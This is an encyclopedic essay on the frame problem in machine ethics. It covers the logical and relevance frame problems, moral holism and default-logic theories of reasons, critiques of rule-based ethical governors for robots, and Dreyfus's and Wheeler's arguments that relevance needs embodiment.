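# Embodied, situated, self-learning machines as an answer to the frame problem in machine ethics, and the obstacles to building them

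## The frame problem and the proposed way past it

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind, the frame problem, broadly understood, is how a machine can pick out the few facts that matter to a decision without examining everything it knows. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the original version in 1969, as the much narrower problem of how to write down the effects of actions in formal logic. Philosophers took up the name from the late 1970s onwards and gave it the broader meaning.

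The wider problem matters to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. Susan Anderson, a pioneer of the field, described its goal as a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle or set of principles (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*). Such a machine still has to identify which facts its principles apply to. Some philosophers and roboticists think no amount of stored facts and principles will give a machine this ability. They think it would need a body, surroundings to act in, and a history of learning from its own experience.

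### The logical frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes worked with programs that store their knowledge as sentences in formal logic. Such a program has rules for what each action does, and uses them to deduce what will be true after it acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, one rule is that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another is that moving an object puts it in the new position. Object A is red and in the house. The program paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

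The obvious repair is to add the missing statements, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Logicians call these frame axioms. Each is trivial, but a designer needs a great many. A small world with 10 actions and 20 fluents (facts that can change over time) has 10 × 20 = 200 pairs of action and fluent. Most actions leave most fluents unchanged, and each such pair needs its own axiom. If each action changes two fluents, that makes 180 axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of teaching slides, put the total at about twice the number of pairs, because they count one axiom for a fluent that stays true and another for a fluent that stays false. Even with one axiom per pair, a household robot with 1,000 actions and 10,000 fluents would need roughly ten million.

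A designer would like to write one general rule, which is to assume that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, and the rule has to give up conclusions when an exception turns up. For example, it would conclude that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, but would have to withdraw that conclusion if the object was moved into a pot of paint.

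In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a logic of defaults that can express such a rule. If a fact held before an action, and assuming that it still holds afterwards leads to no contradiction, we may conclude that it does. Researchers distrusted the idea for years, as Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. McCarthy had made a related proposal, which preferred accounts of events with as few departures from the normal as possible, and in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a small example in which it fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a man named Fred. Fred should die, but his death is itself a departure from the normal persistence of things, so McCarthy's method could not exclude a story in which the gun somehow unloads itself and Fred lives. Hanks and McDermott thought the example also counted against default logic, but they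 had tested a different default from Reiter's. By 2001 programmers had used a version of his rule in software that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space when several parts of its control system malfunctioned.

Reiter's later solution, from 1991, stays inside classical logic and gives the clearest count. Where the old method asked of each action what it leaves alone, the new one asks of each fluent what could change it. Brachman and Levesque use breakage as their example. An object is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was broken already and the action was not repairing it. Under any other circumstances it is not broken. The general form is:

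F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s))

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P collects the conditions under which the action makes F true of x, and N the conditions under which it makes F false. The formula means that F holds after the action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. Logicians call this a successor-state axiom. Brachman and Levesque list opening a door, using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada among the actions that leave an object's colour unchanged. A single axiom for colour covers all of these without naming them, because it applies to every action. For 10 actions and 20 fluents, the designer now writes 20 successor-state axioms, 10 axioms stating when each action is possible, and some axioms that keep differently named actions distinct.

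The method works only if the designer has listed every way in which every fluent can change and actions have definite results. If many actions affect the same fluent, its axiom grows long. In its basic form, the language also has no durations, simultaneous actions or hidden outside events. Indirect effects are also hard to handle. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch, and the further effects follow from how the device works, which is why the shuttle programmers preferred Reiter's default to the method that builds axioms from a list of direct effects. Even with short axioms, a program still needs an efficient way to infer what has stayed the same. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, treats this as a separate, inferential frame problem and offers a different formalism for it.

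Logicians regard the problem as solved in the sense that, given a full statement of what each action changes, they can state compactly what it does not change, and the common-sense conclusions then follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the problem "more-or-less solved" and describes the available solutions as adequate for logic-based research. This result depends heavily on having the full statement. The subtitle of Schubert's (1990) *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* restricts the method to "worlds with fully specified actions".

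### The relevance problem

The best-known illustration of the wider problem is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story in *Cognitive Wheels* about three robots. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and it does this before the bomb explodes. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but had not inferred that pulling the wagon would also bring out the bomb.

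The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the implications of an action before it acts. There are so many implications that it is still deducing them when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, has instructions to ignore implications that are irrelevant to its task. In the retelling in Conscious Entities' blog post *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), R2D1 is still identifying irrelevant implications when the bomb explodes. It has to produce and examine each implication before setting it aside, so the filtering takes as much time as the search it was meant to shorten.

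Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, called the difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that has moved something must decide which of its beliefs to reconsider, and it will miss the bomb if it stops too soon or never act if it has no way of stopping. Fodor thought the problem was deep because he saw no way to decide in advance what might matter. Scientists testing a theory sometimes find that a fact from a remote field bears on it, and he held that ordinary belief is similar, in that anything an agent knows could turn out to be relevant. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem in this broad sense, as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that shifts with context. The name "relevance problem" distinguishes it from the logical frame problem.

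Programmers have a practical answer, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the facts its action was about and leaves the rest alone. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard changes its record of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains. It does not re-examine the room temperature or the position of the teapot. This works well unless there is a spoon in the cup, in which case the robot makes the same mistake R1 made with a bomb. It fails to record that the spoon has moved too, because the spoon was not part of its goal of fetching a cup.

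In one way, successor-state axioms would have saved R1. If the axiom for location includes the clause that a thing changes place when it rests on a wagon and someone pulls the wagon, the conclusion that the bomb leaves the room follows in a single step. But a designer has to foresee that resting on a wagon will matter in order to include that clause. The axioms also serve what Brachman and Levesque call the projection task, in which someone supplies a series of actions and a statement, and the program determines whether the statement would be true after those actions. The program would answer correctly if someone asked whether the bomb will be outside, but R1 failed because that question never came up. A solution to the logical problem makes each answer easy to compute, but it does not determine which of the innumerable possible questions are worth asking.

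The count of 20 fluents assumed that someone had already divided the world into 20 facts worth tracking. Fodor made fun of this assumption by defining every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. Logic can represent fridgeons, but it gives no reason to ignore them. The designer judged which properties were relevant before writing any axioms.

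One reply to the frame problem is that a large store of knowledge need not be slow to search, since search engines can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions of pages in a fraction of a second. This is correct, and it shows that the size of the store is not the obstacle. But a person typed in those two words, so the example doesn't explain how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

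The other reply, from McDermott, is that people often overlook consequences, as novice chess players do, so it is unfair to demand that a robot never miss one. A machine with limited time could use rules of thumb and accept some errors. Fodor answered that a rule of thumb already draws a line between what to consider and what to ignore, and that McDermott's reply leaves out how to draw it. Fodor's objection seems right as far as it goes, but McDermott is still right to lower the standard. To solve the relevance problem, a machine has to be as competent as ordinary people, who usually notice the bomb, but it need not be omniscient.

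Both Dennett's robots and the teacup robot store their knowledge as explicit sentences, and much of the problem's difficulty comes from that design. Researchers who build robots without such sentences do not face the logical frame problem in their daily work. Philosophers disagree about whether the relevance problem also arises for neural networks, which have no list of sentences to go through.

### From bombs to moral reasons

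The same problem arises when a robot overlooks a moral consideration instead of a bomb. A hospital robot delivering medicines might find that its quickest route runs through a side room where a family is sitting with a patient who died an hour ago. The robot's map shows an open door and a clear path, and its records may include the death. But delivering medicines gives it no reason to look for a grieving family, just as fetching a cup gives a robot no reason to look for the spoon. A designer who hears of the incident can add a rule about bereaved families, but that rule will not cover a patient undressing or a child who is frightened of machines.

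Principles do not remove the difficulty, because a machine still has to recognise what they apply to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program called MoralDM, by Dehghani and colleagues (2011), which weighs consequences but becomes less sensitive to them when a "sacred value" is at stake. This design is sensible when someone has already described the case to the program, but in the side room the hard part is recognising that a sacred value is at stake.

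### Embodied, situated, self-learning

The proposed way past the problem is to build a different kind of machine instead of adding knowledge to a detached reasoner. Researchers often group the proposals under one heading. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use "embodied AI" as a broad term for several research programmes, and discuss it against the background of AI's classical problems, including the frame problem. The argument is better judged by considering embodiment, situatedness and self-learning separately, since a machine can have any one of them without the others.

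A system is embodied if it has a body whose sensing and movement shape what it can do and learn. A welding arm in a car factory that replays a stored path is embodied to a modest degree, because its joints and reach determine which welds it can make, and sensors in the joints keep it on its path. It does not learn, and it is not situated, because it would make the same movements if the car were missing.

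A situated system acts continuously in an environment that responds to its actions, rather than answering isolated questions about that environment. A share-trading program with fixed rules is situated because its orders move prices, other traders react, and it must then respond to what they do. However, it has no body and does not learn.

A self-learning system changes its behaviour through its own experience, and continues to do so after its makers deploy it. An email filter that adjusts itself whenever its user marks a message as junk is one example. The filter has no body and is hardly situated, since it sorts messages one at a time and takes no part in the correspondence.

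This last definition is narrower than the ordinary notion of machine learning. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify new moral dilemmas by giving it examples along with the answers he took to be correct. The network learned from those answers rather than from acting and seeing the results.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

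1. Judging the ethical implications of an act requires finding the considerations that are relevant to it, and these come from an open-ended set.
2. Whether a fact counts as a reason for or against an act, and how strongly, depends on what other reasons are present. No list of reasons made in advance is therefore enough.
3. Finding and weighing reasons without such a list takes a background of skills, concerns and unstated understanding, and only a system with a body, a situation and its own learning history can have that background.
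4. So only such a system could judge the ethical implications of its actions.

This argument is a reconstruction from writers who were answering different questions. Fodor is the main source for the first premise in its general form, but he wrote about belief and did not discuss ethics here. He would not have gone on to the third premise, since he thought that the mind works largely by inference over sentence-like representations. He took the frame problem to be a fundamental barrier to explaining the mind's central processes computationally, but he did not conclude that AI researchers should build robots with bodies. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* provides an ethical counterpart of the first premise, restating the problem of giving machines human values as "how do we make relevant to AI what is relevant to humans?"

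The second premise, which its defenders in moral philosophy call the holism of reasons, goes further than the first. An open-ended set of considerations can never be fully listed, but a designer could hope to keep extending the list. If holism is true, even the considerations already on the list have no fixed weight. An "urgent" label on the hospital robot's order is usually a good reason to interrupt people, but it is no reason at all if the medicine was for the patient who has just died.

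The third premise draws on Hubert Dreyfus, Wheeler and Cannon, each of whom holds part of it. Dreyfus and Wheeler drew on Martin Heidegger's account of everyday skilled activity, and their writing on the frame problem concerns intelligent action in general. Cannon does address values, and lists embodiment among the conditions under which things show up as relevant to human beings. But Cannon claims that AI will share human values to the extent that its designers give it these features. That bodies help does not establish the "only" in the premise, because something else might help too.

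The argument is weakest at that word. The second premise, if true, rules out lists. The third offers an alternative, a background that comes from living in the world, but the conclusion follows only if there is no other alternative. Guarini's network is a small example of what another might look like. Whatever sensitivity it has to the features of a case comes from training on examples, with no body and no rules written out beforehand. It is far from a success, since it had trouble with reclassifying cases and Guarini himself conceded that learning from cases is not sufficient for machine ethics. But the second premise does not rule out systems of this kind, so a defender of the argument needs a separate reason for thinking that they must all fail.

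The third premise also combines three requirements, and it is possible to accept one without the others. Someone might agree that a machine has to act in a responsive environment before it can tell what matters but see no need for limbs, or might insist on a body but not require the machine to keep learning after it leaves the factory. Evidence for one requirement is not evidence for the other two, although experiments with robots often vary several of them together.

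The conclusion is about judgement, which in this argument means picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them and reaching a verdict on what to do. None of the four steps establishes whether the verdict would then move the machine to act.

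## The argument that moral reasons depend on one another

The second premise is that, because of the holism of reasons, no list of reasons made in advance is enough. Moral philosophers have debated both holism and this inference for decades, mostly without machines in mind. The debate is between particularists, who think that morality does not depend on principles, and generalists, who think that it does. It has left holism better supported than the inference.

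### The borrowed book

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the main defender of holism about reasons, gives an example that Berker (2013) includes in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, a set of teaching notes. Suppose you have borrowed a book from your neighbour Ann. The loan is a reason to return it to her, and if nothing else bears on the matter, you should. Then you learn that Ann stole it from the town library. Dancy holds that the loan now gives you no reason at all to return the book to Ann, and you should take it to the library.

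Dancy's example can be extended. You learn that the librarian found out about the theft last year and told Ann to keep the book. It is now hers, so the loan is a reason again and you should return the book to her. Then you hear that she has an exam on it tomorrow, which strengthens the reason to return it today. The fact that you borrowed the book from Ann stayed true throughout, but its weight as a reason changed three times.

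Dancy calls the theft a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason, and the exam an intensifier. An enabler is a fact that another fact needs in order to be a reason. Disabling a reason differs from outweighing it. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you are driving an injured stranger to hospital, the promise is outweighed but is still a reason, and you owe the friend an apology. If someone extracted the promise from you by threats, Dancy thinks it never gave you a reason, and you have nothing to apologise for.

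Holism says that any reason could count differently in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) points out that a holist can still accept that some facts do in practice count the same way every time. In his later defence of holism, which relies less on examples, Dancy argues that reasons for belief already work this way. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe it is not red. He thinks the same is true of reasons in everyday practical matters and in art, and finds it incredible that moral reasons should work differently. Berker doubts the claim about reasons for belief. Many theorists of knowledge would say that how things look was never the basic reason for the belief, and it is harder to construct a case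 where whatever supports believing that 1 + 2 = 3 counts against believing it.

Berker's notes also give the most promising reply to the book case, which is that Dancy has described only part of the reason. The whole reason is that you borrowed from Ann a book that she rightfully owns. This would always favour returning the book, but it was never true in Dancy's case because Ann had stolen the book. Dancy objects that the whole reason would have to include every enabler and the absence of every disabler, so it would grow to cover nearly everything about the case and be useless to anyone deliberating. Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such additions for any of Dancy's examples.

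Other critics accept that many reasons vary but insist that some do not. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. He adds that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Returning a book matters because of a more basic reason, such as respect for what people own, and that reason may be constant.

Much of this disagreement makes little practical difference to someone building a machine, because the machine has to check who owns the book whether ownership is part of the reason or a condition on it. Berker's estimate of three or four additions matters more to the argument. A designer could write down the conditions on each reason if there are only a few, but if they are endless, holism gives the second premise the support it needs.

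### Whether holism rules out principles

A short general principle can accommodate holism, the view that the same fact can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. One example is the rule that one should return a borrowed book to the lender unless the lender stole it and the owner has not since let the lender keep it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue against Dancy that holism leaves open whether reasons vary in a pattern that someone could codify. They cite Kant as a generalist whose view allows for such variation. On their reading, he thought that promoting a person's happiness counts in favour of an action when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all. They describe the argument from holism to particularism as "unsound or question-begging" in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007).

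Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle that happened to fit all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, then a principle that counts only such pleasures as good is no accident, even though it makes the value of pleasure depend on context. An engineer could be even less troubled, because a machine with an accidentally complete set of rules would still reach the right verdicts. But if only luck could have made such a set exist, nobody should expect to find it, which is a reason not to go looking.

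McKeever and Ridge also give a positive argument that a finite set exists. Some people judge well in situations that are new to them. McKeever and Ridge argue that they could not do this reliably unless a limited number of considerations can be reasons and a limited number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. Critics reply that we gain knowledge in other fields without principles, or that even a wise person's skill can fail in entirely new circumstances. The second reply helps the machine builder, because if human judgement also fails when a case is strange enough, a machine could match it without rules for every possible case.

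Particularism also makes the relevance problem harder. If any fact could be a reason in a suitable context, then nothing distinguishes pain from the colour of someone's shoelaces before the context is known. McKeever and Ridge call this flattening the moral landscape. It leaves an agent with no idea which facts to check first. Some particularists therefore say that pain is bad by default, meaning that we need an explanation when it is not bad but none when it is. This would help a machine a great deal, because it could check for pain first and for shoelaces only when something prompted it. McKeever and Ridge doubt that most versions of the distinction between default and other reasons can do what particularists want. Whether or not they are right about the metaphysics, a particularist who relies on default reasons has given the designer a list that can be written down.

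A further difficulty is how reasons combine into a verdict. A combinatorial function is a rule that takes all the reasons in a case and returns right or wrong. The simplest would add up their weights. Particularists deny that any finite formula expresses this function. Berker has argued that this leaves them without a clear notion of what a reason is, because saying that a fact "counts in favour" of an act means little if we cannot state how counting in favour affects the verdict.

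Holism may well be true of many reasons, but the conclusion that the second premise draws from it still does not follow. The book shows that a simple list of reasons with fixed weights will fail, but ruling out lists that include conditions and exceptions requires a separate argument that the conditions never end.

### From the frame problem to moral norms

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) offer such an argument in four steps, beginning with the mind instead of with examples of reasons.

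1. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as computation, in which the mind transforms representations according to rules that a programmer could write down.
2. This approach has run into the relevance problem and has not overcome it, although people pick out what is relevant all the time.
3. Human thinking therefore does not seem to work, at least not throughout, by rules of that kind.
4. People do master moral norms. If they can do this without such rules, their mastery does not require that general principles capture morality completely.

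Horgan and Timmons conclude that the frame problem's lessons "bode well" for the view that no set of exceptionless general principles fully systematises moral norms. They are right to be cautious, because the first three steps concern how people think, whereas the conclusion concerns what morality is like. Fluent speakers see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to state the rule it breaks, but the grammar may still be a system of rules. Similarly, a person might see what is right without using principles, even though principles determine what is right.

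The fourth step does remove an argument that a generalist might make, that morality must consist of principles because otherwise nobody could learn it. If people judge what is relevant without explicit rules in the rest of life, they could do so in ethics too. The conclusion does not count against hedged principles, such as that lying is wrong in normal conditions, because these allow exceptions.

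If the argument succeeds, it counts against machines that apply explicit rules to explicit representations, the approach its first step describes. It gives no reason to think that other kinds of machine would fail, and nothing in it concerns bodies. It also draws on the relevance problem, so it cannot independently support a premise meant to add something to that problem.

### Machines that decide by rule

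The most direct application of the argument is to autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an objection to such weapons that better engineering could not remove. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, they thought that existing objections tended to rest on shortcomings that later machines might not share. One of their two objections concerns the reasons for which a machine acts. The other is that nobody can codify moral judgement. They argue that moral decisions require judgement that no decision procedure can replace, and that a machine has only the procedures its makers gave it, so it will lack that judgement however good its sensors are.

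This premise is easier to defend than Dancy's particularism. A generalist can accept it, because a principle may be a useful guide even if applying it takes sensitivity to the case. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains that too many writers treat the rejection of "mechanical" moral decisions as unique to particularism.

The argument is weakest in its step from morality to machines, because the meaning of "rule" changes. In the premise about morality, a rule is something like "do not fire on a surrendering soldier". In the premise about machines, it is an instruction in a program. A neural network follows instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and these contain no moral rules. Any moral sensitivity in a language model, as in Guarini's network, comes from training, and no one can read it off as a set of principles. So even if morality is uncodifiable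 in the sense of the first premise, a program might still track it. Philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so in theory there is a mapping from complete descriptions of cases to verdicts. They also agree that this mapping is not a moral principle, because it would be enormously long and full of irrelevant detail. A person could not use it, but a machine that approximated part of it could reach correct verdicts without having a moral principle.

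The objection is much stronger against machines whose designers write moral rules into them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a detailed example, software for military robots that he called an ethical governor. As Klincewicz (2015) describes it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, the governor stores constraints drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Subsystems supply evidence about civilians, likely collateral damage and proportionality. The decision takes the form of a long if-then statement, and the robot fires only when the evidence satisfies every condition in the "if" part. Arkin hoped that robots without fear, anger or exhaustion would commit fewer crimes than soldiers do.

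In one of Arkin's scenarios, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy in a zone where it has permission to attack, with a hospital close by to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The governor then works out whether its constraints permit lethal force. Klincewicz objects that the difficult part is over before this reasoning begins, because someone has already picked out which things near the convoy matter, and the aircraft has somehow already identified them. A real street would also contain a queue outside a bakery, a truck with prisoners in it and thousands of unimportant objects. Klincewicz thinks a governor that can't tell which objects matter would fail as Dennett's robots did, either by examining every possible consequence and never acting, or by acting without examining them and killing people it should have spared.

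Klincewicz treats identifying the objects as a separate difficulty, which he calls the representation problem. Better computer vision would help with that problem, but a system that labelled every object in the street correctly would still have to decide which labels are relevant to the attack. He also reports that Arkin was frank about his simplifications and listed assessing military necessity in the field among the abilities that engineers were unlikely to deliver soon.

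Klincewicz suggests that hybrid systems might roughly solve the relevance problem, with networks sorting information by relevance before a symbolic reasoner draws conclusions. He argues against deploying such weapons because software able to do this would be so complex that hackers could take it over. His objection to the governor therefore applies to a design that starts from facts already sorted, and it leaves open that another part of the machine could do the sorting.

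Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, illustrates the same difficulty with a thought experiment, chosen so that the failure cannot be blamed on the robot's ethics. A robot stands in a room with several coloured towers of soda cans and has one moral rule: it must not knock down a tower that its operator does not own. The red tower belongs to someone who is away. The robot refuses an order to knock it down. The operator then uses simple movement commands to turn the robot towards the red tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives through the cans, because nothing in its knowledge connects going straight with destroying a tower.

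A programmer can add that connection. But the red tower might be hidden behind another, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it, and each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting the towers, adds more ways to reach the same result. If the programmer supplied every inference that could matter, the robot would spend its time working through ways someone might be tricking it.

The operator can also lie. Briggs first imagines a robot that believes whatever people tell it, so the operator says its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. An improved robot trusts its own sensors, but the operator now says the owner has given him the red tower, and the robot knocks the cans down again. Briggs's next robot stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who forgot which tower was which,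 because the robot won't listen to the explanation.

The claim that the owner gave the tower away has the same role as the librarian's gift in the book case. If it is true, the robot may knock the tower down. If it is false, the robot does wrong by knocking it down, even though it follows a correct rule correctly. A set of rules can state what a change of ownership would imply, but to find out whether ownership has changed, the robot needs knowledge of people, including what the operator believes and is trying to do. Briggs concludes that a moral robot needs this understanding of other minds as well as a solution to the relevance problem, and he sees no obstacle in principle to either.

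### Reasons as default rules

Arkin's conditional and Briggs's one rule are simple, so their failures could be due to crude logic, and much better logic is available. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) develops a theory of reasons from the default logic that Reiter invented for the logical frame problem, and applies it to Dancy's argument. In this theory, a reason is the premise of a default rule. For example, having borrowed a book is a reason to return it because a default rule leads from borrowing the book to returning it. Another rule can override this one, or it can stop applying altogether.

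Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, give the definitions compactly. A default theory has three parts: the known facts W, a set of default rules D, and an ordering < that ranks some rules above others. The reasoner chooses a set of rules S to act on, which Horty calls a scenario. A rule is triggered if W and the conclusions of S together imply its premise. It is conflicted if they imply the opposite of its conclusion. It is defeated if a triggered rule of higher rank has a conclusion that, given W, contradicts its own. Binding rules are those that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated, and a scenario is proper when

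S = Binding(S)

that is, when the rules chosen are exactly the ones that bind. What the agent ought to do follows from the proper scenario. There can be more than one, and on the version Baum and colleagues adopt, the agent may then follow any of them.

For the book, begin with two rules:

- Loan: if you borrowed the book from Ann, give it to Ann.
- Library: if the library still owns the book, take it to the library.

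In this example, Library ranks above Loan, and W includes the fact that you cannot give the book to both Ann and the library. While you know only about the loan, Loan is the only triggered rule, so {Loan} is proper and the book goes to Ann. When you learn about the theft, Library is triggered too, and it defeats Loan because it ranks higher. The set {Loan} is then no longer proper, but {Library} is, so the book goes to the library.

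The verdict is correct, but the reasoning does not match Dancy's. Loan is still triggered, so the loan is still a reason and merely loses to a better one. The difference shows if the library has closed for good and nobody has inherited its books. Library is then not triggered, nothing defeats Loan, and the theory requires you to return stolen goods to the thief because you borrowed them from her. Horty's extended theory covers what philosophers call undercutting, in which one fact removes the force of a reason instead of outweighing it. It allows rules about other rules:

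- Theft: if Ann stole the book, set Loan aside.
- Gift: if the library let Ann keep the book, set Theft aside.

A rule is no longer triggered once another rule has set it aside. The table adds the facts one at a time and includes the closed library as a variation.

| What you know | Rules that bind | Rule set aside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You borrowed the book from Ann | Loan | None | Give it to Ann |
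| Ann stole it from the library | Theft, Library | Loan | Take it to the library |
| Ann stole it, but the library has closed for good | Theft | Loan | No duty to give it to Ann |
| Ann stole it, but the library later let her keep it | Gift, Loan | Theft | Give it to Ann |

The ranking of Library over Loan is no longer needed, because Theft removes Loan before the two can conflict. The same fact about borrowing is a reason in the first and last rows but not in the middle two. Dancy described this pattern, and four short rules reproduce it. So the dependence of reasons on one another is not in itself an obstacle to writing them down for a machine.

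The logic also has gaps. It determines defeat by comparing rules in pairs, so three lesser reasons for an act cannot jointly overcome one greater reason against it. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2016) list how reasons accumulate among the topics that earlier work, including Horty's, had treated inadequately or not at all. Logicians may solve this problem.

A more serious limit is that Theft is on the list because the story included a theft. Suppose you open the book on the way to Ann's house and find a stranger's medical results between the pages. No rule covers them. Loan still applies, so a machine with these rules would hand over the book with the results inside, just as the bomb travelled with the battery.

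Baum and colleagues let the machine acquire its rules instead of giving it all of them at the start. Their agent moves around a small grid and learns by reward to deliver a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about, and some fall into the water and will drown without help. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. A module called a moral shield removes the moves that the agent's current rules forbid, and reward guides the choice among the rest.

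Suppose the agent has already learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. Now one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent has not ranked its two rules, so it chooses at random between two proper scenarios. If it waits, a "moral judge", who may be a human observer, tells it that it should have attempted the rescue because the person was drowning. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule and will go to the rescue in future. Baum and colleagues worked through this example on paper and left the evaluation of their method to later research.

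The correction produces a fixed ranking of reasons. After learning from one case, the agent would also push past five people on the bridge to reach one in the water, because its label for the bridge records only that someone is there, not how many people. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes how Horty's framework would remedy this by letting further reasons set the ranking in each case, but someone or something would have to supply those reasons too.

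Machine ethicists have proposed several sources for a machine's moral rules. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson derive a decision principle for one domain at a time from cases in which ethicists agree about the right action. Where there is no consensus, they would not let machines act on their own. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) has people choose and rank a hospital care robot's principles beforehand, and describes everything in the robot's world with a fixed, finite set of variables. Both approaches are reasonable for a narrow job with few surprises, but both require people to settle what kinds of fact can matter before the machine starts work.

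The moral judge is more flexible, but it has the same limit, less obviously. The agent receives the morally relevant facts of each situation already labelled, and any reason the judge gives has to be one of those labels. Someone who saw the hospital robot cross the side room could tell it that it should have gone round because a family was grieving there. Without a label for grief, the robot could not store the correction as a rule. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose doing without a separate ethics module. They take from Aristotle the idea that practical wisdom comes from familiarity with particular cases, and would have the whole system form its dispositions by interacting with its environment and observing people who act well. Such a machine would have to learn what grief looks like, and that it matters, in the same way as it learned everything else.

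## The argument that relevance needs a body, surroundings and a history

A robot has to be able to notice grief before it can learn that grief matters. According to the third premise, only a system with a body, surroundings to act in and a learning history of its own can have the background needed to notice it. The premise's defenders give different reasons for each requirement, some much better than others.

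### Situations that already make sense

Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research for more than four decades, thought that programs go wrong at the first step, recognising what kind of situation they are in. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, a program has to identify two dots in a picture as eyes. It can do this only if it has already recognised a face. To recognise the face, it has to separate features such as hair from shadows and highlights, and it has reason to look for those features only in a wider setting where faces are likely, such as a home. Then it has to recognise the home. If the program identifies every context by its relevant features, and needs a wider context to determine which features are relevant, it always has to identify another context first.

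Dreyfus thought this regress arises because the program starts with brightness values or isolated facts, which have no significance of their own, and uses rules to add significance. The rules don't specify when they apply, so the program needs more rules for that. He also thought that people never start with data that has no significance. He took from Heidegger the observation that we hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon, and that it takes a very artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise. Heidegger used the word "thrownness" to mean always finding oneself in a situation where things already matter.

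Dreyfus also doubted that anyone could write a context down. Wheeler illustrates this with the computer he uses to write a paper, which is part of being an academic. The computer also runs games, which connects it to arguments with his son about how long to play them, and through those to being a good parent. Dreyfus thought that people cope with such a network through skill, which he did not think could be reduced to knowledge of facts. Experience changes how things look to a skilled person. For example, a city's streets look like ways of getting to places to someone who has learned to find their way around it.

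A nurse who opened the door of the side room where the family is sitting would see at once that she should leave quietly. On Dreyfus's account, her needs, abilities and years on the ward have already organised what she sees, so she does not first register four people, a bed and a low noise level and then work out what they imply.

This describes the nurse's experience well, but fast processing that she is unaware of could still produce that experience. Wheeler mentions David Marr's influential theory of vision as an example of the view Dreyfus opposed. In Marr's theory, the visual system works from patterns of light on the retina to the shapes of objects, and significance is added afterwards. Wheeler accepts Dreyfus's description but thinks it remains incomplete until someone explains how an ordinary physical mechanism could be "thrown". He points out that scientists usually keep a theory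 that has problems until they have a rival that works.

Also, the regress is a problem only for systems that start with meaningless elements and use rules to add context. Some systems without bodies may not work that way. For example, a language model's attention mechanism adjusts its representation of each word based on the words around it.

### Wheeler's two frame problems

In trying to supply the missing mechanism, Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act fluently and appropriately within one context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say in advance how many there will be.

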